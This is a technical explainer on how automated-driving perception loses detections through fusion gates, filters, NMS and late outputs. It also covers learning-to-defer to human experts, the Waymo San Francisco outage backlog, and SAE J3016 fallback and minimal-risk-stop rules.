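The software also has to decide whether a camera detection and a radar detection belong to the same object. It usually uses a gate, which is a maximum distance between the two measured positions. If the camera is misaligned by one degree, a person 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to the side. With a gate of half a metre, the software treats the two measurements as separate objects, each seen by one sensor. A rule that keeps only objects seen by both sensors then deletes both, although both sensors detected the person. A wide gate avoids this, but it may pair one person's radar echo with another's camera box and report one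 person instead of two.

### Relevance filters

Some filters are designed to remove real objects. A radar measures how fast an object moves towards or away from it. After allowing for the car's own speed, software can use this measurement to separate moving vehicles from stationary objects that also return echoes, such as signs, bridges and metal covers in the road. Some driver-assistance systems ignore stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for a bridge, but this also filters out stopped cars and people standing still.

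A person walking across the road can look stationary to radar too. Suppose she is 50 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, walking straight across at 1.4 metres per second. Her speed along the radar's line of sight is only about 1.4 × 3/50 = 0.08 metres per second. A filter that discards anything slower than 0.5 metres per second would remove her echo. If the car also requires radar and camera detections to agree, it would then discard the camera's detection as unconfirmed.

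Other filters discard objects outside the car's path. Pan and colleagues' braking system does this, and Uber's software did it with unknown objects. Such a filter correctly removes the woman while she waits on the pavement. But if it deletes her instead of marking her as irrelevant for now, the planning software has no record of her when she steps into the road.

### Detecting a miss while driving

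Test drives reveal false positives more readily than misses. *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that test drivers can easily flag a false positive because it often makes the car stop or swerve needlessly. Missing a pedestrian who stays on the pavement has no visible effect. The paper notes that the detectors of its time produced many more misses than false positives. Its method looks for inconsistencies, such as an object that the detector finds in one image but not in the next, or in the view from one of two cameras but not the other. The method can't reveal a person whom the detector misses in every image from both cameras.

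In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) trained a second model that uses a traffic-sign detector's internal features to raise an alarm when the detector misses a sign. At a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs, 89.9% of its alarms were correct on a Belgian dataset and 90.8% on a German one. For every 100 missed signs, the model therefore caught 80 and raised eight or nine false alarms.

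The share of correct alarms depends on how often the detector fails, so it is harder to build a useful alarm for a better detector. If the same number of images contained 10 missed signs instead of 100, the model would catch about eight of them. With nine false alarms as before, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct.

Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could also warn when an early stage of Faster R-CNN gives a region a high score but the output contains no detection there. Whenever the network had a fitting box but scored it as background, that stage had already selected the region as likely to contain an object. The researchers did not build such a system. It would need a way to ignore most regions, since the early stage proposes 1,000 per image, and it couldn't catch the 20% of misses for which no proposed region fitted the object.

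### Why an empty list is ambiguous

After all these stages, the planning software may receive an empty list because nobody is there, because fog has hidden the man and the woman, or because a filter has removed their detections. No later calculation can determine the cause from the list alone.

The cause can change what the car should do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is at a particular crossing, and the detector misses 5% of people when its view is clear. If the list is empty and the view is clear, the probability that someone is there is

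(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

ignoring false alarms. If a van blocks the view completely, the empty list provides no information and the probability stays at 10%. With the earlier threshold of about 2% for braking, the car should continue in the first case and slow down in the second. Software that receives only the empty list has to treat both cases alike.

Engineers can add the missing information to the message in several ways:

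| Addition | What it lets the planning software distinguish |
|---|---|
| A grid that marks each area as free, occupied or unknown | An empty area from one the sensors could not observe |
| A probability of existence for each object, including unconfirmed ones | A doubtful pedestrian from no pedestrian |
| The distance at which each sensor can currently detect a person | A clear road from one in fog |
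| A timestamp and a message counter | A new empty list from an old one |
| The location and reason for each deletion | An area with no candidates from one where NMS or a filter removed some |

Which addition would help the woman depends on where the software lost her. If NMS deleted her box, the planning software could use a deletion record to infer that the man's box may contain more than one person. If the tracker still needs a third hit to confirm her, a probability of existence would let the car slow down before then. If the detector never drew a box around her, there is no deletion to record, but a grid can still help.

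The grid helps only if the software marks an area as free on positive evidence, such as a lidar beam that passed through it. If it marks every area without a detection as free, the grid contains the same error as the list. Marking areas as unknown when there is no evidence either way also creates a problem, because there is unknown space behind every parked van, and a car that treated all of it as occupied could hardly move through a city. The planning software therefore also needs an estimate of how likely a person is to step out and how soon they could reach the car's path.

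## When is a late output as bad as no output?

Every list of detected objects is slightly out of date when the planning software receives it, because sensing and processing take time. Molloy and McDermid therefore count a difference between the list and the real surroundings as hazardous only if it is significant. Whether a delay is significant depends on how close the danger is and how fast the car is moving.

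### Timing failures

Much of the vocabulary for late outputs comes from research on networked computers. *Understanding Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Cristian, 1991) classifies the ways a server can fail. *Distributed Systems* (Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg, 1994) summarises part of this scheme, in which an omission failure means the server doesn't respond and a response failure means it responds incorrectly. The lecture slides *Fault Tolerance* define a timing failure as a correct output that falls outside a specified interval. A waiting client can't tell whether the server has crashed or is just slow.

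*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) also names failures in which both the content and the timing are wrong. One is a halt, in which the output stops changing. Silence is the special case of a halt in which nothing arrives. A camera driver that keeps resending its last image has halted but is not silent, so a receiver that checks only whether messages arrive won't detect the failure.

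Suppose a car's planning software waits 200 ms for each list of objects from the detector and then plans without it. If a list arrives after 250 ms, the software deletes it unread, and the car behaves as if the detector had never sent it. The detector had a timing failure, but the planning software treats it as an omission. If the software accepts late lists, the harm depends on how late they are.

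### Deriving the deadline

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and react to it within that interval. The standard defines the interval for faults, but subtracting the reaction time from the time available before a hazard also gives a deadline for a slow detector.

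Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, write the stopping distance as

d = v²/(2a) + vL

where v is the speed, a the maximum deceleration and L the delay between sensing and braking. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, each 100 ms of delay adds 1.39 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². Braking takes 13.8 metres, so it must begin within the first 11.2 metres, which the car covers in 0.81 seconds. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, the software has about 0.5 seconds. If images arrive every 100 ms and the tracker must detect the pedestrian in three of them, up to 0.3 seconds pass before the third image arrives, leaving as little as 0.2 seconds to process it.

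If the result arrives 100 ms after that deadline, the car hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. At 200 ms the impact speed is about 22 km/h, and with no result it is 50 km/h. A late result still reduces the impact speed until it is about a second late, when the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes act. Software that discards every late result could therefore turn a 16 km/h collision into a much faster one, unless a newer result arrives soon afterwards.

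When the software does discard late results, they add to the detector's misses. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of images and 1% of results are late, and the two are independent, the share of images without a usable detection is

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 2.98%.

Misses and delays may not be independent, since a crowd can cause both. Suppose 10% of images show crowds, where the detector misses 11% of pedestrians and returns 10% of its results late. Elsewhere it misses 1% and is never late. Overall, the miss rate is 2% and the late rate is 1%. The combined rate of missed or late detections is 2.89%, slightly below the 2.98% expected if misses and delays were independent. But in crowds the combined rate is 1 − 0.89 × 0.90, or about 20%.

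### Delay in driving tests

Weng and Yun added delays to a network that drives a simulated car from camera images. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 91% of routes and collided on at most 25%. At 150 ms collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms the car collided on 83–100% of routes. At delays of 100 ms or more, the time between new commands was as long as the delay, so the results don't separate the effects of late commands from those of infrequent ones. Each configuration had only 12 runs.

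Other systems degrade more gradually. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports a driving score only about 20% higher at 20 results per second than at one per second. One driving model, VAD, was more sensitive to delay than the other, UniAD, apparently because VAD drove faster.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (*Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, 2026) argue that further training can't repair a late output, because the network still acts on old observations. Training can teach it to predict ordinary movement during the delay, but not events that the old images gave no sign of. They therefore exclude models that are too slow for a vehicle before comparing accuracy. On a full-scale vehicle, this removed the two highest-scoring candidates, neither of which could complete a trip. The model they selected passed four of five trips.

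They measure the time from the newest camera image to the finished plan, on the vehicle's own computer under normal load. The network's processing time alone can show that a model is too slow, but not that it is fast enough.

### Why processing time varies

*Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) reports inference times for eleven driving algorithms. The range in the table is the slowest time minus the fastest.

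| Model | Task | Mean time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Object detection | 173 ms | 57 ms |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detection | 413 ms | 128 ms |
| LaneNet | Lane detection | 82 ms | 282 ms |
| PINet | Lane detection | 127 ms | 263 ms |
| DeepLabv3 | Labelling each pixel | 149 ms | 19 ms |

Newer hardware is faster, but the causes of variation in processing time remain relevant. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then examines each one, so it takes longer on a busy street than on an empty road. The duration of its final processing step had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of objects detected. For YOLOv3, which evaluates a fixed number of boxes, the correlation was only 0.43.

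In the heaviest simulated rain, two of the models ran faster because they found fewer candidates to process. PINet's mean time fell from 229 to 190 ms and Faster R-CNN's from 321 to 309 ms. A short processing time can therefore mean that the detector is finding less.

Sharing a computer had a much larger effect. When Liu and colleagues ran object detection, pixel labelling and localisation together, the longest delays for detection and labelling approached four seconds. The message combining all three results had an average delay of 773 ms and a maximum of more than ten seconds. A longer message queue reduced the variation.

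Some of the delay comes from moving data between programs. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) estimates that faster communication within the computer of one full-scale automated vehicle would save 232 ms on average, the time it takes to travel 3.2 metres at 50 km/h. Combining sensors can add more delay. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), cameras typically deliver 30–60 images per second but lidar only 10–20 scans, so software may have to hold one sensor's data until the other's arrives.

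Liu and colleagues fixed the processor speed, so their results don't account for heat. An overheated processor slows down to protect itself, which may make many results in a row late. *Lotus* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a controller to limit this by setting the processor speed twice per image, at the start and again once the number of proposed regions is known. In tests on a small computer board and a phone, the controller reduced variation in latency by up to 73%.

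Attackers can also construct inputs that slow a detector down, a threat that *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) tries to counter through training.

Because of this variation, an average is a poor guide to how often results miss a deadline. Huang and colleagues use the 95th percentile. If that percentile equals the deadline, 5% of results are late, or one every two seconds at ten images per second. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for automotive computers, uses the 99.9th percentile, which would mean one late result every 100 seconds. Its developers chose that level partly because a stricter one would need more samples and a longer test.

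### Scoring detectors against the present

An ordinary accuracy test compares a detection with the image it came from, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) defines streaming accuracy, which compares the latest available output with the scene at the moment of evaluation.

A box that fits its image perfectly can still fail if it arrives late and is scored against the object's present position. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 60 cm wide and she walks across the camera's view at 1.4 m/s. After 0.14 seconds she has moved a third of the box's width, and the IoU between her old box and her present position falls to 0.5. With the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a box that arrives any later counts as both a missed person and a false detection.

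Li and colleagues found that streaming accuracy is highest for a model of intermediate speed and accuracy. They also found that a detector can sometimes reduce the delay by waiting for a new image. If images arrive every 100 ms and processing takes 190 ms, the newest available image is already 90 ms old when the detector finishes its first. If the detector always starts on the newest available image at once, the information in use is 330 ms old on average. If it waits 10 ms for a new image each time, the average falls to 290 ms.

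Later detectors predict where objects will be. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) introduced StreamYOLO, a network trained to output the boxes for the next image. This works when processing takes less time than the gap between images. *DaDe* (2022) warns that StreamYOLO can collapse when processing takes longer, because it can predict only one image ahead. With 33 ms between images and 80 ms of processing, its prediction would be 47 ms out of date when it was output.

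More recent work handles delays that aren't known in advance. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests camera systems under random delays and checks their predictions at several later times. *Bend the Clock* (2026) uses event cameras, which report changes in brightness instead of complete images, and predicts where objects will be when the output becomes available.

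### What to do when a result is late

| Response | Main hazard |
|---|---|
| Reuse the last output | People who have just stepped into the road are missing, and others are in old positions |
| Extrapolate the last output | New people are still missing, and anyone who turns or stops is in the wrong place |
| Return an early, rough answer | The planning software may treat an incomplete list as complete |
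| Switch to a smaller model | Small or distant objects may disappear, possibly when the scene is busiest |
| Declare a timeout | The car loses a result that could still have helped, and needs a fallback |

Reusing a command is riskier than reusing a plan. Repeating a command to steer left keeps the car turning after it should have straightened. If the software reuses the planned path instead, it can compare that path with the car's current position and correct the steering. Huang and colleagues show that, if the steering control reliably reduces deviations from the path, the loss from reusing the plan is limited by how much the plan should have changed during the delay.

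*Beyond Planning* (2026) used one driving network to compare two ways of controlling a car between perception updates. The driving score collapsed at five updates per second when the car held its last command, but hardly changed when a fast controller kept calculating new ones. Neither method can respond to a pedestrian who appeared after the last image.

Old data is most dangerous when it carries a new timestamp. Suppose a tracker receives nothing from the detector, so it resends its last list of objects with the current time. The planning software checks the timestamp and accepts the list as 10 ms old, although the list comes from an image that is 400 ms old. At 14 m/s, the car has travelled 5.6 metres in that time. If the list is empty, the software may treat the road as clear when someone has since stepped into it.

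A timestamp has to record when the sensor made the measurement. In Liu and colleagues' system, each program copies the image's original timestamp and sequence number onto its result. An object list that combines data from several sensors needs a separate time for each object and sensor, because a new radar echo could otherwise make an old camera classification look current. An extrapolated object should keep the time of its last real detection.

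Switching models can work if the software switches at the right moment. Weng and Yun's simulated car used smaller images on most of the route and full-size ones near traffic lights. This reduced red-light violations to 15, from 42 with smaller images throughout, under the looser of the two delay limits they tested. The simulation supplied the information that a light was near, but a map could do the same on real roads. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) also adjusts the balance between speed and accuracy to suit the scene. A simple rule that chooses the smaller model whenever the detector is slow would choose it in crowds, where many people are partly hidden.

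A timeout lets a system treat a late answer as an explicit abstention, whether the answer was due from a component or a person. Choosing the deadline is like choosing a confidence threshold. LaneNet took less than 160 ms in more than 95% of cases, but its slowest result took about 340 ms. A deadline of 340 ms would have accepted every result in that test, while a deadline of 160 ms would have rejected fewer than 5%, including correct ones. The software should also stop the abandoned calculation. Liu and colleagues' deadline-based scheduler let late tasks continue, and its processing times varied more than those of the other schedulers they tested. They note that stopping late tasks would reduce this variation but also the number of images processed.

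### Limiting misses within a window

A late result counts as a miss if the receiver can't use it. An average miss rate doesn't show how the misses are spread. Three misses in 100 images may be harmless if they are far apart, but three in a row can delay braking by 0.3 seconds. Engineers can limit such clusters by requiring at most m misses in any k consecutive images, which real-time researchers call a weakly hard constraint.

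The numbers m and k can come from the same deadline as before. In the example with the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the software had about 0.5 seconds. If processing takes 0.2 seconds, the car is sure to get only three images in time, and the tracker needs a hit in all three. If processing takes 0.1 seconds, the car gets four images, so the requirement is at most one miss in any four.

With the combined omission rate of 2.98%, and independent images, the probability of at least one miss in three images is

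1 − 0.9702³ ≈ 8.7%.

The probability of two or more misses in four images is

1 − 0.9702⁴ − 4 × 0.0298 × 0.9702³ ≈ 0.5%.

Cutting processing time by 100 ms therefore reduces the chance of braking too late from 8.7% to 0.5%, if the faster detector is at least as accurate. In the crowded scenes, where the combined rate was 20%, the chance of two or more misses in four is still about 18%.

Even if only 0.5% of windows broke the four-image limit, a car that takes ten images per second and always has a pedestrian in view would break it in about 180 of the 36,000 windows that start in an hour. Engineers can't guarantee that a learned detector will stay within the limit in any given window, so they also have to state how often it may fail. SMIRK's requirement allowed two or more misses in only 1% of five-image sequences. Testing such a limit requires continuous recordings, because engineers can't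 tell from separate images whether misses occur together.

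## What happens when abstained cases go to people?

When a model abstains, the case often goes to a person. Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same cost, which is accurate only if the person does equally well on every case. But a doctor examining a mole or an operator answering a car's request for help can be wrong or late, and some cases are much harder for them than others.

### Learning to defer

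*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. With a fixed penalty for each rejection, a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment would pass those cases on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore replace the fixed penalty with the person's expected loss on each case, and call the method learning to defer.

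Let q be the probability that the person gets a particular case right. If every error costs 1, the expected loss is 1 − p_max when the model answers and 1 − q when the person does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, also allow a charge c for consulting the person. The model should then defer when

q − c ≥ p_max.

If the model is right with probability 0.70 and the doctor with probability 0.60, the model should answer, although a fixed threshold of 0.95 would have sent the case to the doctor. If the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.97, deferring raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.04, so the model should defer when there is no penalty for using the doctor's time, but not when that penalty, c, is 0.05.

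The model has to learn q, the probability that the person is right, from a record of the person's past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's list of classes. For each training example, the loss rewards a high score for the true class and, if the person got that example right, a high score for "defer" as well. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the softmax score for each class approaches its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the score for "defer" approaches q/(1 + q). If two classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the person is right with probability 0.9, the scores are about 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. "Defer" has the highest score, which is correct because the person is more likely to be right than the model would be if it chose the more probable class.

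Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets a simple model be fitted mainly to the cases that people handle badly. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A classifier limited to a straight boundary would perform poorly on both groups if it had to handle both, but it can do well on the smaller group alone.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that this makes the system fragile. The classifier is worst on the cases it was meant to hand over, so it does badly if the experts are unavailable and it has to answer those cases itself. Alves and colleagues therefore train the two parts separately. That gives up some of the benefit of specialising, but it seems the safer choice for a system that must keep working without its experts.

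Both original methods treat the person's behavior as fixed. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a black box that may have information the model lacks, and they tested their method on simulated decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag's method requires samples of the expert's decisions. Samples from people working alone on ordinary cases may not show how the same people perform when they receive only the difficult cases and know that a model abstained on them.

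### How accurate are people on deferred cases?

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied deferral to people using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal, which can be hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. The model deferred about 1% of images, which the researchers estimated would reduce the time people spent on a month's photographs from 302 hours to about three.

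Bondi and colleagues then showed 198 people 80 deferred images each. For each image, participants were told nothing about the model, only that it had deferred, only its prediction, or both. They were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. The researchers did not measure effort, but they suggest that participants concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image.

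Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over images with and without the deferral message, because people and the model tended to find the same images difficult. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction could help less. When it was wrong, people were less sure and easier to mislead. On the images the model got wrong, accuracy was 41.9% when participants saw only the prediction, compared with 50.6% under the other three messages.

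These results also show that average accuracy can be misleading. In the data used to design the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time. An engineer who used that figure for q would have the model defer whenever its own probability was below 0.96. If the engineer instead used participants' accuracy on deferred images, which was 58.4%, the threshold would be 0.58. The comparison is rough, because the participants were not the same people as the volunteers and the researchers chose the test images so that the model was wrong on half of them. But a deferral rule selects difficult cases by design, so q has to be estimated from difficult cases.

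Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same messages to work everywhere. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, although the other effects differed slightly.

### When clinicians know that the AI has abstained

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying effect from a hospital experiment with 259 clinicians. The clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. Each condition has its own treatment. A model scored each condition separately, so it could abstain on one and answer the others.

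Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One group of clinicians saw all the model's scores. For the other group, the software withheld scores likely to do harm and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table gives the results for the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Harmful scores withheld |
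|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 42 when the model abstained and 31 when they had no model. For respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

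Clinicians may have read the model's abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though every clinician in that group had first confirmed that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". If so, a declared abstention had the same effect as a silent omission. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily as explanations.

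The missed-treatment rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

The two experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared people who knew about a deferral with people who saw the same image without being told. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who knew about a deferral with clinicians who had no AI, and never tested withholding a score without telling the clinician. Their software also used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld scores were correct. A real system would have to use something like a confidence threshold and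 would probably withhold more correct scores. The cases without AI always came first, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

### Ungradable images and triage lists

When screening software rejects a case, the person who takes over may be in another building. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied software used in Thailand to screen photographs of the eye. They found that it rejected many images as ungradable and that patients then had to go elsewhere.

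Suppose, as an invented example, that a screening programme photographs the eyes of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an eye disease. The software rejects the photographs of 20% of patients, and the disease is as common among them as among the rest, so 20 of the 100 patients with the disease need to see a specialist. If only half of them go, and the specialist finds the disease in all who do, the programme misses ten patients because of rejections. The software finds 95% of the cases it grades, or 76 of the remaining 80, so the programme misses another four because of wrong answers. In total it finds 86 of the 100 patients, although the software's sensitivity is 95%.

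If people with the disease are more likely to have blurred or dark photographs, the programme is more likely to lose those people. Taking another photograph during the same visit would reduce the loss, as would having someone at the clinic read the rejected photographs.

Triage software can delay a patient without rejecting anything. It moves scans that look urgent to the top of a radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads every scan. Suppose 40 scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. In random order, a scan waits 117 minutes on average. If the software moves ten to the top, those wait an average of 27 minutes and the other 30 wait an average of 147. An urgent scan that the software fails to flag waits, on average, half an hour longer than it would have without the software.

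The software can still be worth using. If it flags seven of eight urgent scans, their average wait falls from 117 minutes to 42. But a scan that the software couldn't process also stays among the 30, where it looks the same as one the software classified as not urgent. Marking it as "not assessed" would let the radiologist read it sooner.

### Fatigue and limited capacity

A person's accuracy can change during a day's work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy women.

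Mou and colleagues let q vary over time. Their network uses a record of whether the expert's recent answers were correct, and defers less when the expert is doing badly. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, though with simulated experts. Once deployed, the system can learn whether an expert was right only on cases it deferred, and only if someone later checks the answer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead uses the number of cases the person has already handled. Each deferral raises that count, so sending a case to someone now can make them less accurate on later ones.

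People can also take only so many cases. Without a limit, ordinary learning to defer would send every case to one expert if that expert were better than the model and all the other experts. Alves and colleagues set a limit for each person and assign a whole batch of cases together. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of getting case 1 right and a 90% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each can take one case. Giving case 1 to Ana because she is better at it leaves case 2 to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.80. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

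A limit on each person's workload still doesn't account for the time cases spend waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send questions to a queue of human experts. The paper's rule has the same form as Chow's, but the rejection cost includes the congestion that one more case adds to the queue.

Suppose the loss is 100 for a wrong answer, 5 for a review, and 1 for each minute a case spends in the queue. One expert takes two minutes per review. A case that joins behind b others spends 2(b + 1) minutes in the queue, including its own review, so the loss from deferring it is 5 + 2(b + 1) if no more cases arrive.

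| Cases ahead in the queue | Cost of deferring | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 29 | 65 | 0.35 |

If more cases arrive, each deferral also delays the cases behind it, so the threshold should be even lower. When the queue is full, the system has to give the model's answer, however doubtful it is.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, which the experiments above give good reason to doubt. Their system also learns how reliable the model is only from the questions it defers, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. If its initial estimate of the model's accuracy is too high for one kind of answer, it may stop deferring those answers and never correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate until it has enough expert reviews. In a test on medical questions,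 taking the queue into account made no difference when experts kept up, but it was essential to keep costs low when they fell behind.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's automated taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

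Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's explanation. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a person a request to confirm its choice. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog. Some replies came late enough to add to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and then returned them to their depots in groups.

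Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how many people answered them, or how long the replies took, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach an operator. If requests then fall to 40 a minute, the operators need about another 17 minutes to clear the backlog.

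The cars wait a total of about 18,300 minutes. With 100 requests a minute instead of 150, the operators would have kept up and the cars would have waited almost no time. The extra 1,000 requests therefore caused an average of about 18 minutes of waiting each, most of it for the cars behind them, although no single car waited longer than ten minutes.

A deadline can make the backlog worse. If a confirmation is useful only within two minutes and operators answer the oldest request first, every car that asks after the fourth minute will get its reply too late, because 200 requests will already be waiting. If the software deleted expired requests, operators could answer about two thirds of new ones in time. The remaining cars would still need a safe way to proceed without a reply.

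Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor management of the queue could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of operators would explain. He noticed that some taxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. He also suggested that the cars may have rejected the operators' recommendations, or that the power failure may also have cut their wireless connection, neither of which Waymo's account mentions.

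### One cause, many requests

The number of operators a company needs depends on whether its cars' requests for help are independent. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars makes an average of 40 requests a minute, each for its own reason, such as a badly parked van or an unclear hand signal. The number in any one minute then varies by about 6 (the square root of 40) either way. A centre that can answer 100 a minute would almost never fall behind.

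A power cut removes that independence because all the cars in the area meet the same problem and send their requests together. Testing cars one at a time wouldn't reveal this, since a single car at a dark junction gets its reply within seconds. Fog, a software update or a new kind of road sign could have the same effect, and so could a new scanner that makes a hospital's model reject most of its images. The rejection cost in Chow's rule therefore depends on how many other units are abstaining at the same time.

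Hiring enough operators for the worst day would be expensive, and they would have little to do on most other days. When many requests have the same cause, the company can instead answer them once for the whole fleet. Waymo said it was giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could pass dark traffic signals "more decisively". In effect, this lowers the confidence a car needs before it proceeds without requesting help.

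Whether that is safe depends on what the confirmations were preventing. In the invented example, the cars could avoid the backlog by acting on their own in the one-third of cases where they are most confident. If they are wrong in 1% of those 1,000 cases, they make ten errors and save 18,300 minutes of waiting, or about 31 hours per error. That is a good trade if an error means hesitating at an empty junction, but a very bad one if it means pulling out in front of a bus. Waymo has not published how often its operators corrected a car at a dark signal, so it is unclear which is closer to the truth.

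## What do vehicle standards and regulations require when automated driving cannot continue?

A car that asks a remote operator for help and gets no reply in time still has to do something safe. Most rules for this situation use terms from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The engineering association SAE International last revised it in 2021.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's maker intends it to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. If a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or the car leaves its ODD, the fallback is for a person to take over or for the car to stop. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the automated manoeuvre that brings the car to that state.

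*Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples of how the condition can vary. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, stop gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

J3016 assigns the fallback to a person or to the system according to the level of automation:

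| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The driver, with assistance | The driver |
| 3 | The system, within its ODD | A "fallback-ready user", after a request to intervene |
| 4 | The system, within its ODD | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

Levels 1 and 2 have separate rules, such as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) on driver assistance, because the driver is always responsible for watching the road.

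At Level 3, the user may look away from the road but must respond to requests to intervene and to obvious vehicle failures such as a broken suspension. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after a request. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the user gets no request and feels nothing unusual.

J3016 uses "fallback" more narrowly than a hazard analyst would. It requires either a system failure or an exit from the ODD, and it defines a failure as involving a malfunction. A detector that misses a half-hidden pedestrian may be working as its developers built it. If it is, and the car is still inside its ODD, neither condition for a fallback applies.

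### Types of stop

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sets minimum requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres in light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It gives detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest types: a straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes without adjusting its steering, and an in-lane stop, in which it also steers to stay within its lane. A second part is planned to cover stops on the road shoulder.

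BSI's *Intelligent transport systems* describes the original proposal, which had five types. The other three ended in an adjacent lane, on the shoulder or in a parking lane. The final draft grouped the types into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops, and added a clause on changing type during the manoeuvre.

A straight stop needs the least information because the car doesn't have to know where its lane is. But if a car on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres brakes from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² with its wheels pointing straight ahead, it travels about 96 metres and stops about 4.7 metres to one side of its original path, which is more than the width of a lane. From 50 km/h, it would stop only about 0.3 metres to the side.

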